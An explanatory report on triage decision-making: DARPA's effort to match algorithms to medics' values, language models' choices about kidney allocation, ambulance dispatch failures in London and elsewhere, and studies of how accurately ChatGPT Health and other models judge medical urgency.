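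Kitware's *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) calculates an alignment score as the percentage of cases, excluding ties, in which the algorithm picks the option closest to the target. DARPA wanted a score that would also predict whether people trust the algorithm. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the agency planned to show triage professionals the decisions of a tuned algorithm, an untuned one and a human colleague, without revealing which was which, and then ask whom they would delegate to.

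### What the medics chose

McVay and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The tuned algorithm matched its target better than the untuned one on all four traits and on combined profiles taken from real participants. When participants had to choose between the two algorithms, they picked the tuned one 85% of the time.

Alignment had a much weaker relationship with their trust ratings. The correlation was 0.22 for single traits and 0.23 for several traits at once. Squaring either figure shows that alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. This is compatible with the 85%, because a forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, and someone who would rather use neither algorithm still has to pick one. The 85% also does not show how often medics would prefer a human colleague to either algorithm.

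DARPA originally planned to devote the second phase to mass-casualty events, but according to Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 instead extended the work to cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the competing goals are keeping data confidential, accurate and available. For example, taking an infected hospital server offline may protect patients' records but leave doctors unable to read them.

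Kitware describes its new target in two different ways. In one account, the goal is to raise the preference for tuned over untuned algorithms from 60% to 85%. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), it is to raise the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. McVay and colleagues' result reaches the first target, at least for triage, but does not measure progress toward the second, because participants could not keep the decision for themselves.

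### DARPA's case for matching

Turek, who managed the programme at its launch, argued that the usual ways of testing AI require people to agree on the right answer, but that trusted professionals disagree about these decisions. He also rejected a single built-in set of values, because combat and commanders' intentions change quickly.

DARPA took its approach from medical imaging. Radiologists may disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. An outline that falls within that range counts as comparable to a human's.

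The comparison supports the modest claim that an algorithm within the experts' range is doing something at least one medic would do. But experts who outline an organ are estimating where its real edge is. Medics who disagree about how much a thief's guilt should count may have no correct answer to estimate, so the range of their answers shows only what medics think.

Matching also has a practical advantage, because a medic who remains responsible for the casualties can more easily predict what a matched algorithm will do and answer for it afterwards.

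### Why willingness to delegate is weak evidence

Suppose one seat is left on a helicopter. Evacuation would raise the survival chance of a soldier from the medic's own unit by 10 percentage points, and that of a soldier from another unit by 30. A medic with a strong affiliation focus would send the first soldier, and so would an algorithm tuned to that medic. The algorithm would get a perfect alignment score and the medic might gladly delegate to it, but the choice would save 0.2 fewer lives in expectation. A colleague without that loyalty would be just as happy with an algorithm that made the opposite choice.

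An algorithm can copy mistakes as well as values. If a medic tends to underestimate how badly older people are hurt in falls, an algorithm closely matched to that medic will do the same, and the medic will see nothing wrong with its choices.

DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) sets a higher standard, AI that "we're willing to trust" without being foolish to do so. The delegation test measures only willingness, and people can be willing for poor reasons. In an experiment cited in *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations?* (2021), people followed a robot's instructions in a high-risk situation even after seeing it make mistakes. In a study of kidney decisions, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), one participant liked the idea of following a computer's answer because it would spare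 them guilt.

People can also make the same choice for different reasons. Two medics may both treat the same soldier first, one because he is bleeding fastest and the other because he is an officer, and they will disagree about the next case. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment that separates agreement on the decision from agreement on the reasoning. The experiment tests which AI adviser people would consult, which they would let draft a message for them, and which they would let act on their behalf.

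Some of the programme's traits are also only partly matters of value. Whether to search for more casualties or stay with the ones already found depends heavily on how many people are missing and how fast those present are getting worse. If a medic habitually stays too long, a machine that copies the habit will save fewer people, which is a worse result even by the medic's own standards.

A better test would include patient outcomes. Kitware already generates synthetic patients with injuries and vital signs. Evaluators could estimate how many of these patients would survive under the tuned algorithm, the untuned one and a human medic, and show professionals those figures before asking whom they would delegate to. A medic who still preferred the matched algorithm after seeing that more patients would die under it would at least be making an informed choice.

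### Which patients do language models choose?

Even without tuning, a language model prioritizes some patients over others. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions that earlier researchers had put to people. Each question described two patients who needed the only available kidney. The one who did not receive it would probably die within a year.

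When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer.

People and models differed more when two considerations conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient regardless of other details. People were more flexible, and might choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission. On questions that had divided people, the models gave more weight to the years of life gained and the hours a patient could work afterwards, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list.

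The models' answers also varied much less. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the answers from each of eight models. Dickerson and colleagues object that this hides reasonable disagreement, which is a fair criticism of an adviser but less clearly a fault in a system that has to decide. If 83% of people would choose patient A, a machine that always chose A would agree with a randomly selected person 83% of the time. A machine that copied the split, choosing A 83% of the time and B 17%, would agree only 0.83 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.17 = 72% of the time. It would also let a random draw from public opinion decide who lived. Dickerson and colleagues recommend showing users several defensible choices and how common each one is, which reports the disagreement without leaving the decision to chance.

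In another test, the researchers added the option to flip a coin. People chose it for many kinds of pairs of patients, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

Some priorities depended on whether the models could see their earlier answers, as they could in the main tests. When the researchers removed that history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from treating drinking as the most important factor to treating age as the most important. A hospital that tested a model in one long conversation could therefore get different priorities when staff asked about each case in a separate conversation.

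Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, found similar instability using real records from the US kidney waiting list. They asked three models to allocate 20 kidneys, each with 15 medically suitable candidates. When blood type, height and weight were left out, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose disproportionately many women, while Gemini 2.0 Pro chose disproportionately many men. Leaving out those details also made Gemini less likely to pick a Black candidate when it chose one person, but more likely to place Black candidates high when it ranked the whole list, so an audit of only one format would have missed one of these effects.

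### Why newer models often chose at random

Three of the researchers behind the coin-flip result later found nearly the opposite. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two kidney patients who were identical except that one had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. That patient had since stopped, and the doctor expected both to recover equally well and live equally long. 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to the patient without that history. The 12 models, tested in 19 configurations, chose "Decide Randomly" in 82.6% of trials.

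In a related set of questions, the models rated patients about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, with an average of 4.43 out of 5 compared with 4.42. But they gave higher agreement ratings to the claim that it would be unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9).

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between patients | Age, drinking, dependents | Past harmful behaviour only |
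| Equal medical prospects | Not stated | Stated |
| Random option | "Flip a coin" | "Decide Randomly" |
| Other questions in the session | More choices between patients | Responsibility and fairness as well |
| Examples of models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |

The difference in the patients is probably the main reason. In the earlier study, heavy drinking could suggest that the new kidney would help less, so a model could count it without judging what anyone deserved. In the later one, the doctor's forecast ruled out that difference in benefit, so a model that did not penalise past behaviour had no other reason to prefer either patient. Hosseini and colleagues give much the same explanation, and the earlier study gives it some support. When its models answered each question without any history, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin for two pairs that differed only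 in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so for one.

The wording of the random option had less effect. Hosseini and colleagues asked five models again with different labels for it. The models picked it in 79.3% of trials when it read "decide randomly", 73.5% when it read "flip a coin", and still 59.1% when it read "decline to choose".

The format of the conversation accounts for more of the difference between the two studies. When Hosseini and colleagues put each question in a separate chat, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. This may be because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Sessions in the later study included repeated questions about whether it would be unfair to count the behaviour. Sessions in the earlier study began with pairs that differed in age, which may have established a habit of choosing.

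The effect of the models is harder to judge because the two studies share only one, Llama 3.3 70B. In the later study, models chose at random more often with extended reasoning on than off (88.0% versus 81.5%), so some of the change may come from newer models that reason for longer. Testing the same models on both sets of questions would settle this.

Hosseini and colleagues also read what five models wrote before choosing. In 97% of the cases where a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, its text mentioned the responsibility and then gave fairness as the reason for setting it aside. These written explanations do not prove what caused the choices, but they make it unlikely that the models overlooked the patient's behaviour.

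The models were not necessarily wrong to differ from people. Because both patients had the same prospects, choosing at random did not lower the expected number of survivors, so people who favor equal chances and people who favor saving the most lives could both accept it. Hosseini and colleagues do not endorse the human answer either. Models trained to agree with the majority would more often pass over people who had once smoked or drunk heavily.

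### Are people's answers stable enough to copy?

Copying someone's values assumes they would give roughly the same answer next week. Keswani and colleagues tested this less formally by interviewing 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Four changed an opinion during the interview, and six expressed doubt about their decisions. One participant said the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's future quality of life.

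The researchers chose two of the three comparisons because many people in an earlier study had changed their answers to them. The interviews may therefore understate how stable people's views are on easier cases, but guidance for a triage algorithm matters most on the hard ones.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a later study of kidney decisions, followed people's answers over time. It reports that some participants changed how they decided, for instance by considering fewer factors. For participants whose answers and decision processes were unstable, models trained on their choices made more errors as time passed.

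Changing one's mind can be an improvement. Someone who stops counting work hours after thinking about disabled patients arguably has a better view than before, but an algorithm trained on their first answer would still count work hours. Asking people again after discussion might produce better guidance, though it would take longer.

People also combine considerations in ways that simple models miss. One interviewee gave having two dependents the same weight as having one, saying that losing a parent is a terrible loss for any child. A model that gives each dependent the same number of points would count two children as twice as important as one. Ten of the 20 interviewees used this kind of threshold or something similar.

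Even so, people's choices are partly predictable. Dickerson and colleagues showed language models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. The examples helped little, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 57.2%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82.4%. This suggests Kitware has good reason to have the language model rate the options but make the final choice by arithmetic. The neural network's predictions would still differ from the person's choices about one time in six, though some of those differences may come from the person's own inconsistency.

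There is some evidence that In the Moment's traits predict more than questionnaire answers. McVay and colleagues found that medics' scores predicted how they behaved in a less scripted virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and how they responded to threats. This makes the scores more credible as a measure of how medics act, but it does not show whether the scores would remain stable after a year or a difficult deployment.

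### Experts, the public or a published rule

Clinicians are best placed to judge how quickly a chest wound gets worse or how much an operation will help, but that knowledge gives them no special authority on whether a thief should wait for treatment. Matching each algorithm to one medic could also make a casualty's place in the queue depend on whose algorithm happens to be running.

The public has a stronger claim to decide questions of value, because anyone may end up in the queue. But public opinion can be harsh, as the 67.6% who passed over the patient with a harmful habit suggest, and some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees would also have counted a criminal record against a patient. Most people in these studies were from Western countries, so people elsewhere may answer differently. A majority could also vote for a rule that disadvantages other people, as Taurek's northern islanders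 might vote for a ship that always sails north first.

A published rule lets people see, before they need help, how a service will treat them, and gives them something definite to challenge. It can also exclude some considerations. Larrey's rule of ignoring rank, for example, leaves little room for an affiliation setting. But a published rule can rest on a poor measure, as the ventilator plans did, or leave gaps, as START does when several patients are red.

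A public service could combine all of these sources by asking the public which differences between patients may count, asking clinicians what waiting does to each kind of patient, and publishing the resulting rule for every crew to follow. Some agreement already exists, since almost all of the 20 interviewees ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without being asked, and 17 wanted cautious use of AI with substantial human oversight. Where people remain divided and the patients' prospects are equal, the rule could call for a random choice, as the newer models did.

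Personal matching is easier to defend when the medic bears the consequences. A medic has some right to decide how much danger to accept, and an algorithm planning that medic's route could reasonably respect that limit. With merit and affiliation settings, the consequences fall on patients, who did not choose the medic and may never learn what the settings were.

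## How do these systems break down when demand surges?

Even a triage rule that everyone accepted would fail if the ambulance service lost track of its vehicles. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) explains how this happened in London on 26 and 27 October 1992.

### London, October 1992

The London Ambulance Service commissioned a computer system to take calls, track vehicles and choose an ambulance for each incident, usually without human involvement. At first, staff used it alongside paper records and overrode its suggestions when they looked wrong. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers switched to full computer operation. They removed the paper backup, merged three areas into one, rearranged the control room and had staff use only the vehicles the system proposed. The system still had 81 known faults, including two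 that the service classed as serious enough to stop it working in real operations.

The software needed nearly perfect information about where each vehicle was and whether it was free. Radio black spots blocked some reports. Crews sometimes pressed the wrong status button or none at all, or took a different vehicle from the one assigned. Staff had previously corrected such errors by hand, but the new arrangements made this very difficult. As the day got busier, the errors fed on each other:

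1. The software sent two vehicles to one incident, or sent a distant vehicle when a closer one was free.
2. This left fewer vehicles for later calls. The software also took longer to propose a vehicle when the nearest one it knew of was far away.
3. Calls that already had an ambulance went back on the waiting list, and the software issued "exception messages" about anything that did not fit. Messages that staff had not dealt with generated more messages. The growing lists slowed the computers, and urgent items scrolled off the screen.
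4. Patients waited longer and rang again to ask where the ambulance was. There were too few call-takers, and the average time to answer peaked at about ten minutes on 26 October.
5. Frustrated crews may have become less careful about reporting their status, which would have made the software's information worse still.

At one point, staff cleared the list of exception messages to speed up the computers. This probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

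The inquiry found that crews carried fewer patients on both days than the daily average for October, and that calls were only 6% above average after adjusting for the extra repeat calls. Most of the surge was therefore a result of the failure, although the service's managers said the two days had been unusually busy and Hansard (1992) records the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, blaming "exceptional circumstances". The computers ran as their designers had intended on both days, without crashing, but the design could not cope with bad information.

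### Why losing one ambulance matters so much

In an invented example, a town has ten ambulances, calls come in at random, and jobs vary in length but average an hour. The Erlang C formula, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the chance P that a caller will find every ambulance busy. The average wait for an ambulance to become free is then

P × 60 minutes ÷ (ambulances − calls per hour)

| Ambulances | Calls per hour | Chance that all are busy | Average wait |
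|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 22% | 4 min |
| 10 | 8 | 41% | 12 min |
| 10 | 9 | 67% | 40 min |
| 10 | 9.5 | 83% | 99 min |
| 9 | 8 | 65% | 39 min |
| 8 | 8 | 100% in the long run | keeps growing |

An increase from 9 calls an hour to 9.5, about 6%, more than doubles the wait. At 8 calls an hour, losing one ambulance more than triples the wait. Software that loses track of a free vehicle, or sends a second one to the same incident, has the same effect as taking that vehicle off the road. London's much larger fleet would have absorbed random peaks better, but no fleet can keep up when calls come in faster than its usable vehicles can handle them.

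Emergency phone lines can also fall behind when demand surges. In late 2021, the emergency call service in Victoria, Australia, missed its five-second answering target for most calls, and some callers waited more than ten minutes, according to the state emergency management inspectorate's *Review of Victoria's emergency ambulance call answer performance*.

The obvious remedy is more staff. After the October failure, London put extra call-takers on each shift, and the inquiry reports that this significantly reduced how long callers waited for an answer. Victoria hired more than 150 call-takers and dispatchers and created a reserve for busy periods, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Building A Strong And Resilient Triple Zero System*.

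Reducing repeat calls costs less. The London inquiry suggested that software could use time and location to flag possible duplicates, but leave the decision to a person. Human review matters because two calls from the same street may be about different patients. HealthTimes reports that the Victorian review recommended changing national rules so that callers were less likely to lose their place in the queue.

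### Did the London failure kill anyone?

The inquiry established that far fewer patients than usual got an ambulance within 15 minutes. It did not confirm press reports at the time that the breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, or a union's statement that the computer had "directly led to patients dying". It noted that only a coroner could decide whether a late ambulance had caused a death, and that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 without blaming the service for any of them.

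The coroners' record does not show that the delays were harmless. If a delay lowers the chance of survival from 90% to 88% for each of 200 seriously ill patients, on average 24 of them will die instead of 20. But each of those 24 would probably have died anyway, so a coroner who considered the deaths one at a time might never blame the delay. Estimating how many deaths the delays caused would require comparing death rates for similar patients on those two days and on ordinary days.

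Victoria's review identified 40 "adverse" events between December 2020 and June 2022, and 33 patients died. The inspector-general left the state coroner to decide whether the events had contributed to the deaths, according to the Bendigo Advertiser.

### Long waits at the bottom, crowding at the top

In a surge, services usually protect the sickest patients by sending each free ambulance to the waiting call in the highest category. The table applies this rule to the town with ten ambulances and nine calls an hour.

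| High-priority calls per hour | Low-priority calls per hour | Average high-priority wait | Average low-priority wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 min | 50 min |
| 5 | 4 | 8 min | 1 h 20 min |
| 8 | 1 | 20 min | 3 h 21 min |
| 9 | 0 | 40 min | none waiting |

The average wait across all patients is 40 minutes in every row. If all types of job take equally long on average, changing the order only moves waiting time from one patient to another.

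Low-priority patients have no guaranteed limit on their wait. If high-priority calls alone reached ten an hour, the high-priority queue would keep growing, and low-priority patients might get no ambulance until the surge ended. Other queues commonly address this by raising priority with waiting time. For example, every patient could gain one point a minute, with high-priority patients starting 60 points ahead. A low-priority patient who had waited 90 minutes would then rank above a high-priority patient who had waited less than 30. This prevents endless waits, but someone in more danger may wait longer. None of the inquiries into these failures tested such a rule. It would be safer to have a clinician reassess patients after a long wait, because waiting does not in itself make a patient more urgent.

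The table also shows what happens when the top category fills up. High-priority patients wait five minutes when there are two such calls an hour, but 40 minutes when there are nine, the same as they would with no categories. Over-triage can therefore remove the benefit of triage, much as patients with less serious injuries can fill a hospital after a bombing. The remedy is to rank patients within the category. The Swedish trial offers some evidence that a risk score helps with this, although it included only low-priority patients.

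### Patients who get worse while they wait

London's ambulance dispatch system failed at half past midnight on New Year's Day 2017. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes a patient who was conscious and breathing when the call came in. The call-taker gave the call the second-highest priority, Red 2, for which the national standard was to reach 75% of patients within eight minutes. There were too many Red 2 calls to send an ambulance to each one immediately.

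The call-taker stayed on the line and raised the priority to Red 1 when the patient suddenly got worse. An ambulance arrived in 12 minutes, but the patient had died. The report accepts that the outage and the high volume of calls may have delayed treatment, but leaves the effect of any delay for the coroner to determine. Re-triage worked as intended in this case, but it could not make an ambulance available nearby.

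The report also says there was "good evidence" that extra clinicians in the control rooms helped identify waiting patients who were getting worse. The clinicians gave advice and changed priorities where necessary. This is encouraging, but it comes from the service's own review, which did not compare the night with a similar one without them.

Checking everyone takes a lot of staff time. Suppose 60 patients are waiting and each check takes three minutes. Calling everyone every half hour means 120 calls an hour, or six clinicians working without a break. If patients get worse at random moments, staff will take 15 minutes on average to notice each change, unless someone rings in. Checking every two hours needs only one and a half clinicians, but the average delay rises to an hour. A service short of clinicians could call the patients most likely to get worse more often, though under-triaged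 patients would get fewer checks.

### Learning which answers get an ambulance

A triage script asks everyone the same questions, so people who call often can learn which answers matter. A care-home worker may notice that "trouble breathing" brings an ambulance sooner than "feeling unwell". This is easiest to notice where a single answer can determine the priority, as in Singapore. Call-takers can notice it too, and when an answer is ambiguous, choosing the more serious interpretation gets help to the patient sooner and protects the call-taker from blame.

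Exaggerated calls can quickly crowd the top category. If 20 of every 100 callers are urgent and a quarter of the other 80 learn which phrase gets top priority, the top category doubles to 40 callers, and only half of them are urgent. Honest callers then wait longer, which gives them a reason to exaggerate next time. The inquiries did not measure how often callers or call-takers exaggerate, and a frightened caller who overstates a symptom may believe what they are saying.

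There is better evidence that staff work around a system they dislike. Before 1992, London ambulance crews and stations had some say in which vehicle went to a call, and managers expected the computer to end this. The inquiry called that expectation "misguided or naive", because crews could still send a different vehicle or fail to report their status. Managers blamed wilful misuse for many of the system's problems. The inquiry found no direct evidence of misuse, and judged from circumstantial evidence that it would have been only one of many causes.

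One way to detect gaming is to compare callers' answers with what crews find, as Wang and colleagues did in Singapore. If reports of "trouble breathing" no longer predict what crews find, the service can ask about something the caller can observe instead, such as whether the patient can finish a sentence. The comparison cannot distinguish lying from fear or confusion, so it is better used to revise questions than to punish callers.

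### Going back to paper

London's ambulance service has switched to paper during several computer failures, with very different results. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November 1992, the system slowed and then froze. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time the system sent out a vehicle, and after three weeks none was left. The backup computer did not take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers staff were using. Staff listened to the voice recordings to check that they had not lost any calls, and then switched to paper. The inquiry found little disruption, because few people were calling at that hour.

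London Ambulance Service's computers failed on New Year's Day 2017, and staff could not keep up with calls on paper. The service normally takes 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but on New Year's Day it regularly takes more than 2,500. The card index staff used had the same triage questions as the software but was much slower. Neighbouring services were busy too and could give only limited help, so other agencies answered and triaged 494 calls. The computers were running again within 90 minutes, but staff needed four more hours to enter the paper records and return to normal.

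The service went back to paper overnight on 26 April 2017 for planned maintenance and stayed on paper until 1:30 p.m. because the update failed. It found no measurable delays.

A hypothetical example helps explain the contrast. If handling calls on paper takes twice as long, call-takers who are normally busy 40% of the time will be busy 80% of the time and can cope, but those who are normally busy 80% of the time will have 60% more work than they can do. Testing the fallback only on quiet nights therefore doesn't show whether it will work on a busy one.

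Computers are also more likely to fail when demand is high. The 2017 failure came from a database feature that the service had been unable to clear properly since an upgrade 18 months earlier. Under heavy use, the feature took up all the system's capacity. Overloaded servers also made the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest model miss calls. After the 2017 failure, reviewers recommended more simulation training, particularly for handling several problems at once during very high demand.

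The 1993 inquiry recommended keeping paper printouts for the time being and introducing automation in stages. It said software should assist dispatchers, not replace them, until it was more capable and had almost perfect information on vehicles. London already had some evidence for this approach. From the afternoon of 27 October until the crash on 4 November, staff took calls on the computer but chose vehicles by contacting the nearest station, and this worked reasonably well.

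### The people who never reached the queue

A flash flood struck Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025. Two dispatchers were on duty at Kerrville's police department when the emergency calls began at 2:52 a.m. They answered 435 calls in six hours, including 106 in the busiest hour, according to CBS News' *911 calls from deadly Texas flooding on July 4 are released*.

KSAT (2025) reports that the recordings last 23 hours in total, or about three minutes per call. At that length, 106 calls in one hour would take 5.6 hours, but two people have only two hours between them, or 68 seconds per call. The real shortage may have been smaller, since the recordings could include time that callers spent with other centres after a transfer. Still, the police chief said that dispatchers had to hang up once they had the basic facts and could not help further by telephone. London had kept worsening patients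 on the line, but these dispatchers could not do that for everyone.

Ranking these calls could do little for people rescuers could not reach. The Texas Tribune reports that dispatchers first told callers that rescuers were coming, but around 3:50 a.m. one admitted that help might not arrive. Telling callers this can save lives if they still have time to reach higher ground on their own.

Many people in danger had no way to call for help. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) investigates a summer camp where 25 children, two counsellors and the camp's co-director died. The camp banned mobile phones in the cabins and did not give cabin counsellors walkie-talkies. At about 3:40 a.m., witnesses saw the co-director loading children from one cabin into his car, which the flood then carried away. A counsellor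 in another part of the camp made the first 911 call from the camp at 3:56 a.m., and the camp's management first called at 5:38 a.m.

A better dispatch rule could not have helped those children, because they were not in the queue. The committees found that everyone in the cabins could have walked to higher ground between the flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. and shortly after 3 a.m. But the camp had no written evacuation plan for floods, and nobody used its loudspeakers to tell people to leave. The useful remedies were a plan, a drill and a warning that reached every cabin.

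Rescuers can lose communication too. In Burnet County, which also flooded that month, Heald & Heritage's *After Action Review* (2026) found that the radio network had known dead zones and that there was no established way to alert all the agencies that had agreed to help one another.

In Australia, a telephone fault kept people who had dialled the right number out of the queue. During a network upgrade in September 2025, 455 of 605 emergency calls on the Optus network failed over almost 14 hours, according to James, in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*, which links the outage to two deaths. Ordinary calls found another route (RNZ, 2025), so customers' phones could have seemed to work until they needed an ambulance. Phones should have switched emergency calls to another company's network, but a review found that this could take 40 to 60 seconds. Callers may have hung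 up before the switch was complete, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*.

Over those 14 hours, emergency calls from the affected part of the network fell from about 43 an hour to 11. A dispatcher who looked only at the queue would have seen fewer people asking for help. Software could flag such a drop by comparing each network's calls with the usual number for that time of day, and someone could then make a test call.

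## How well do general-purpose assistants judge urgency?

People can also stay out of the queue because they ask for advice and are told to wait, and that advice increasingly comes from a chatbot. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

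### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health section of ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day test of its advice on urgency that began two days later. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs or blood tests. They ran each of the 60 case descriptions under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down, and whether something made it hard to get care.

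Each response had to give one of four urgency levels. Three physicians had set the right level using clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had a single right answer, and the table covers those.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
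| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The headline figure of 52% comes from only two illnesses. Of the 33 under-triaged responses, 28 concerned an asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood also held too much carbon dioxide, a sign that breathing is failing. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, then advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

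On 27 January, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health directed the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 emergency responses, or 17%. One referee said the 16 conditions made the test look larger than it was, since most of them barely changed the answers.

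Most of the over-triage came from vignettes without measurements, where 95% of the patients who could have stayed at home got more urgent advice, compared with 34% when measurements were included. ChatGPT Health also sent patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours to the emergency department in 35 of 160 responses. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it sent nobody without an emergency there, which may be true of the patients who could have stayed at home, who were typically told to book an appointment.

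### Reassuring relatives and suicide warnings

A remark from a friend or relative that the symptoms were minor did not significantly affect ChatGPT Health's answers when the right answer was clear. It mattered in the other 30 vignettes, where two neighbouring urgency levels were acceptable. In those, when the remark was included, 32 answers differed from ChatGPT Health's usual answer to the case, compared with 8 of 240 without it.

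The paper reports the rise from 3% to 13% as an odds ratio of 11.7, which sounds more alarming. Only 21 of the 40 changed answers were less urgent than usual, and only 3 of all 480 answers in these vignettes fell below the lowest acceptable level. The reassurance made the advice less consistent, but there is little sign that it regularly made ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in showing its suicide warning, a banner that links to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the message gave only symptoms and never when the message also included normal test results.

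Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a statement from the researchers' institution, quotes one of them calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The full counts only partly support that description. The alert banner appeared in 17% of responses when the patient had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, 24% when the thoughts were active but the patient had no method, and 6% when they were passive. Each rate depends on one scenario, so the safest conclusion is that the banner appeared unpredictably. A missing banner also does not mean that the written advice was wrong. Among the psychiatric vignettes with a clear answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 1 response in 64.

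### How much did the format matter?

The standard prompt instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to answer with a letter, even if it would normally ask questions first. OpenAI objected that people don't use the product this way. The company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, Medical Economics reports.

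Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the format had produced the result. In a preliminary experiment with an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

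They then gave the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, gender and so on, to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model saw each case in four formats. For two of the formats, a language model rewrote the case in a patient's own words without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also converted the free-text answers, including their own, into letters.

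| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

The same models could produce an emergency under-triage rate of 17% or 50%, so the 52% is not a stable property of AI models in general. But free text, the more natural format, gave the worst figures. An earlier version of the paper had argued that natural conversation corrects the models' triage, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say this is not true in general.

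Part of the explanation is that the scale has no option between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". In many free-text answers, the advice to the asthma patient was to be seen within hours at urgent care or an emergency department. This was scored as "within 24–48 hours", the same as advice to wait until the day after tomorrow. About 60% of all free-text answers in the patient's words were also conditional, such as advice that a diabetic patient go to hospital if a glucose reading was above a certain level. A single letter cannot record such a plan, and the plan's safety depends on whether the patient can take the reading and acts on it.

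The asthma case described by symptoms alone remains a problem. Across the four formats, the six models sent that patient to the emergency department in only 7 of 42 answers, and ChatGPT Health did so in 1 of 16. The answer key may be partly at fault, because the physician who audited the replication did not agree that the case required an emergency visit. The replication also does not address several of the original findings, because it did not use ChatGPT Health itself, add reassuring relatives or look at suicide banners.

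### Newer models and the price of a missed emergency

Later in 2026, other systems did much better on the same vignettes. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 28 July 2026) tested newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. These caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies but also sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department. In January, ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients there.

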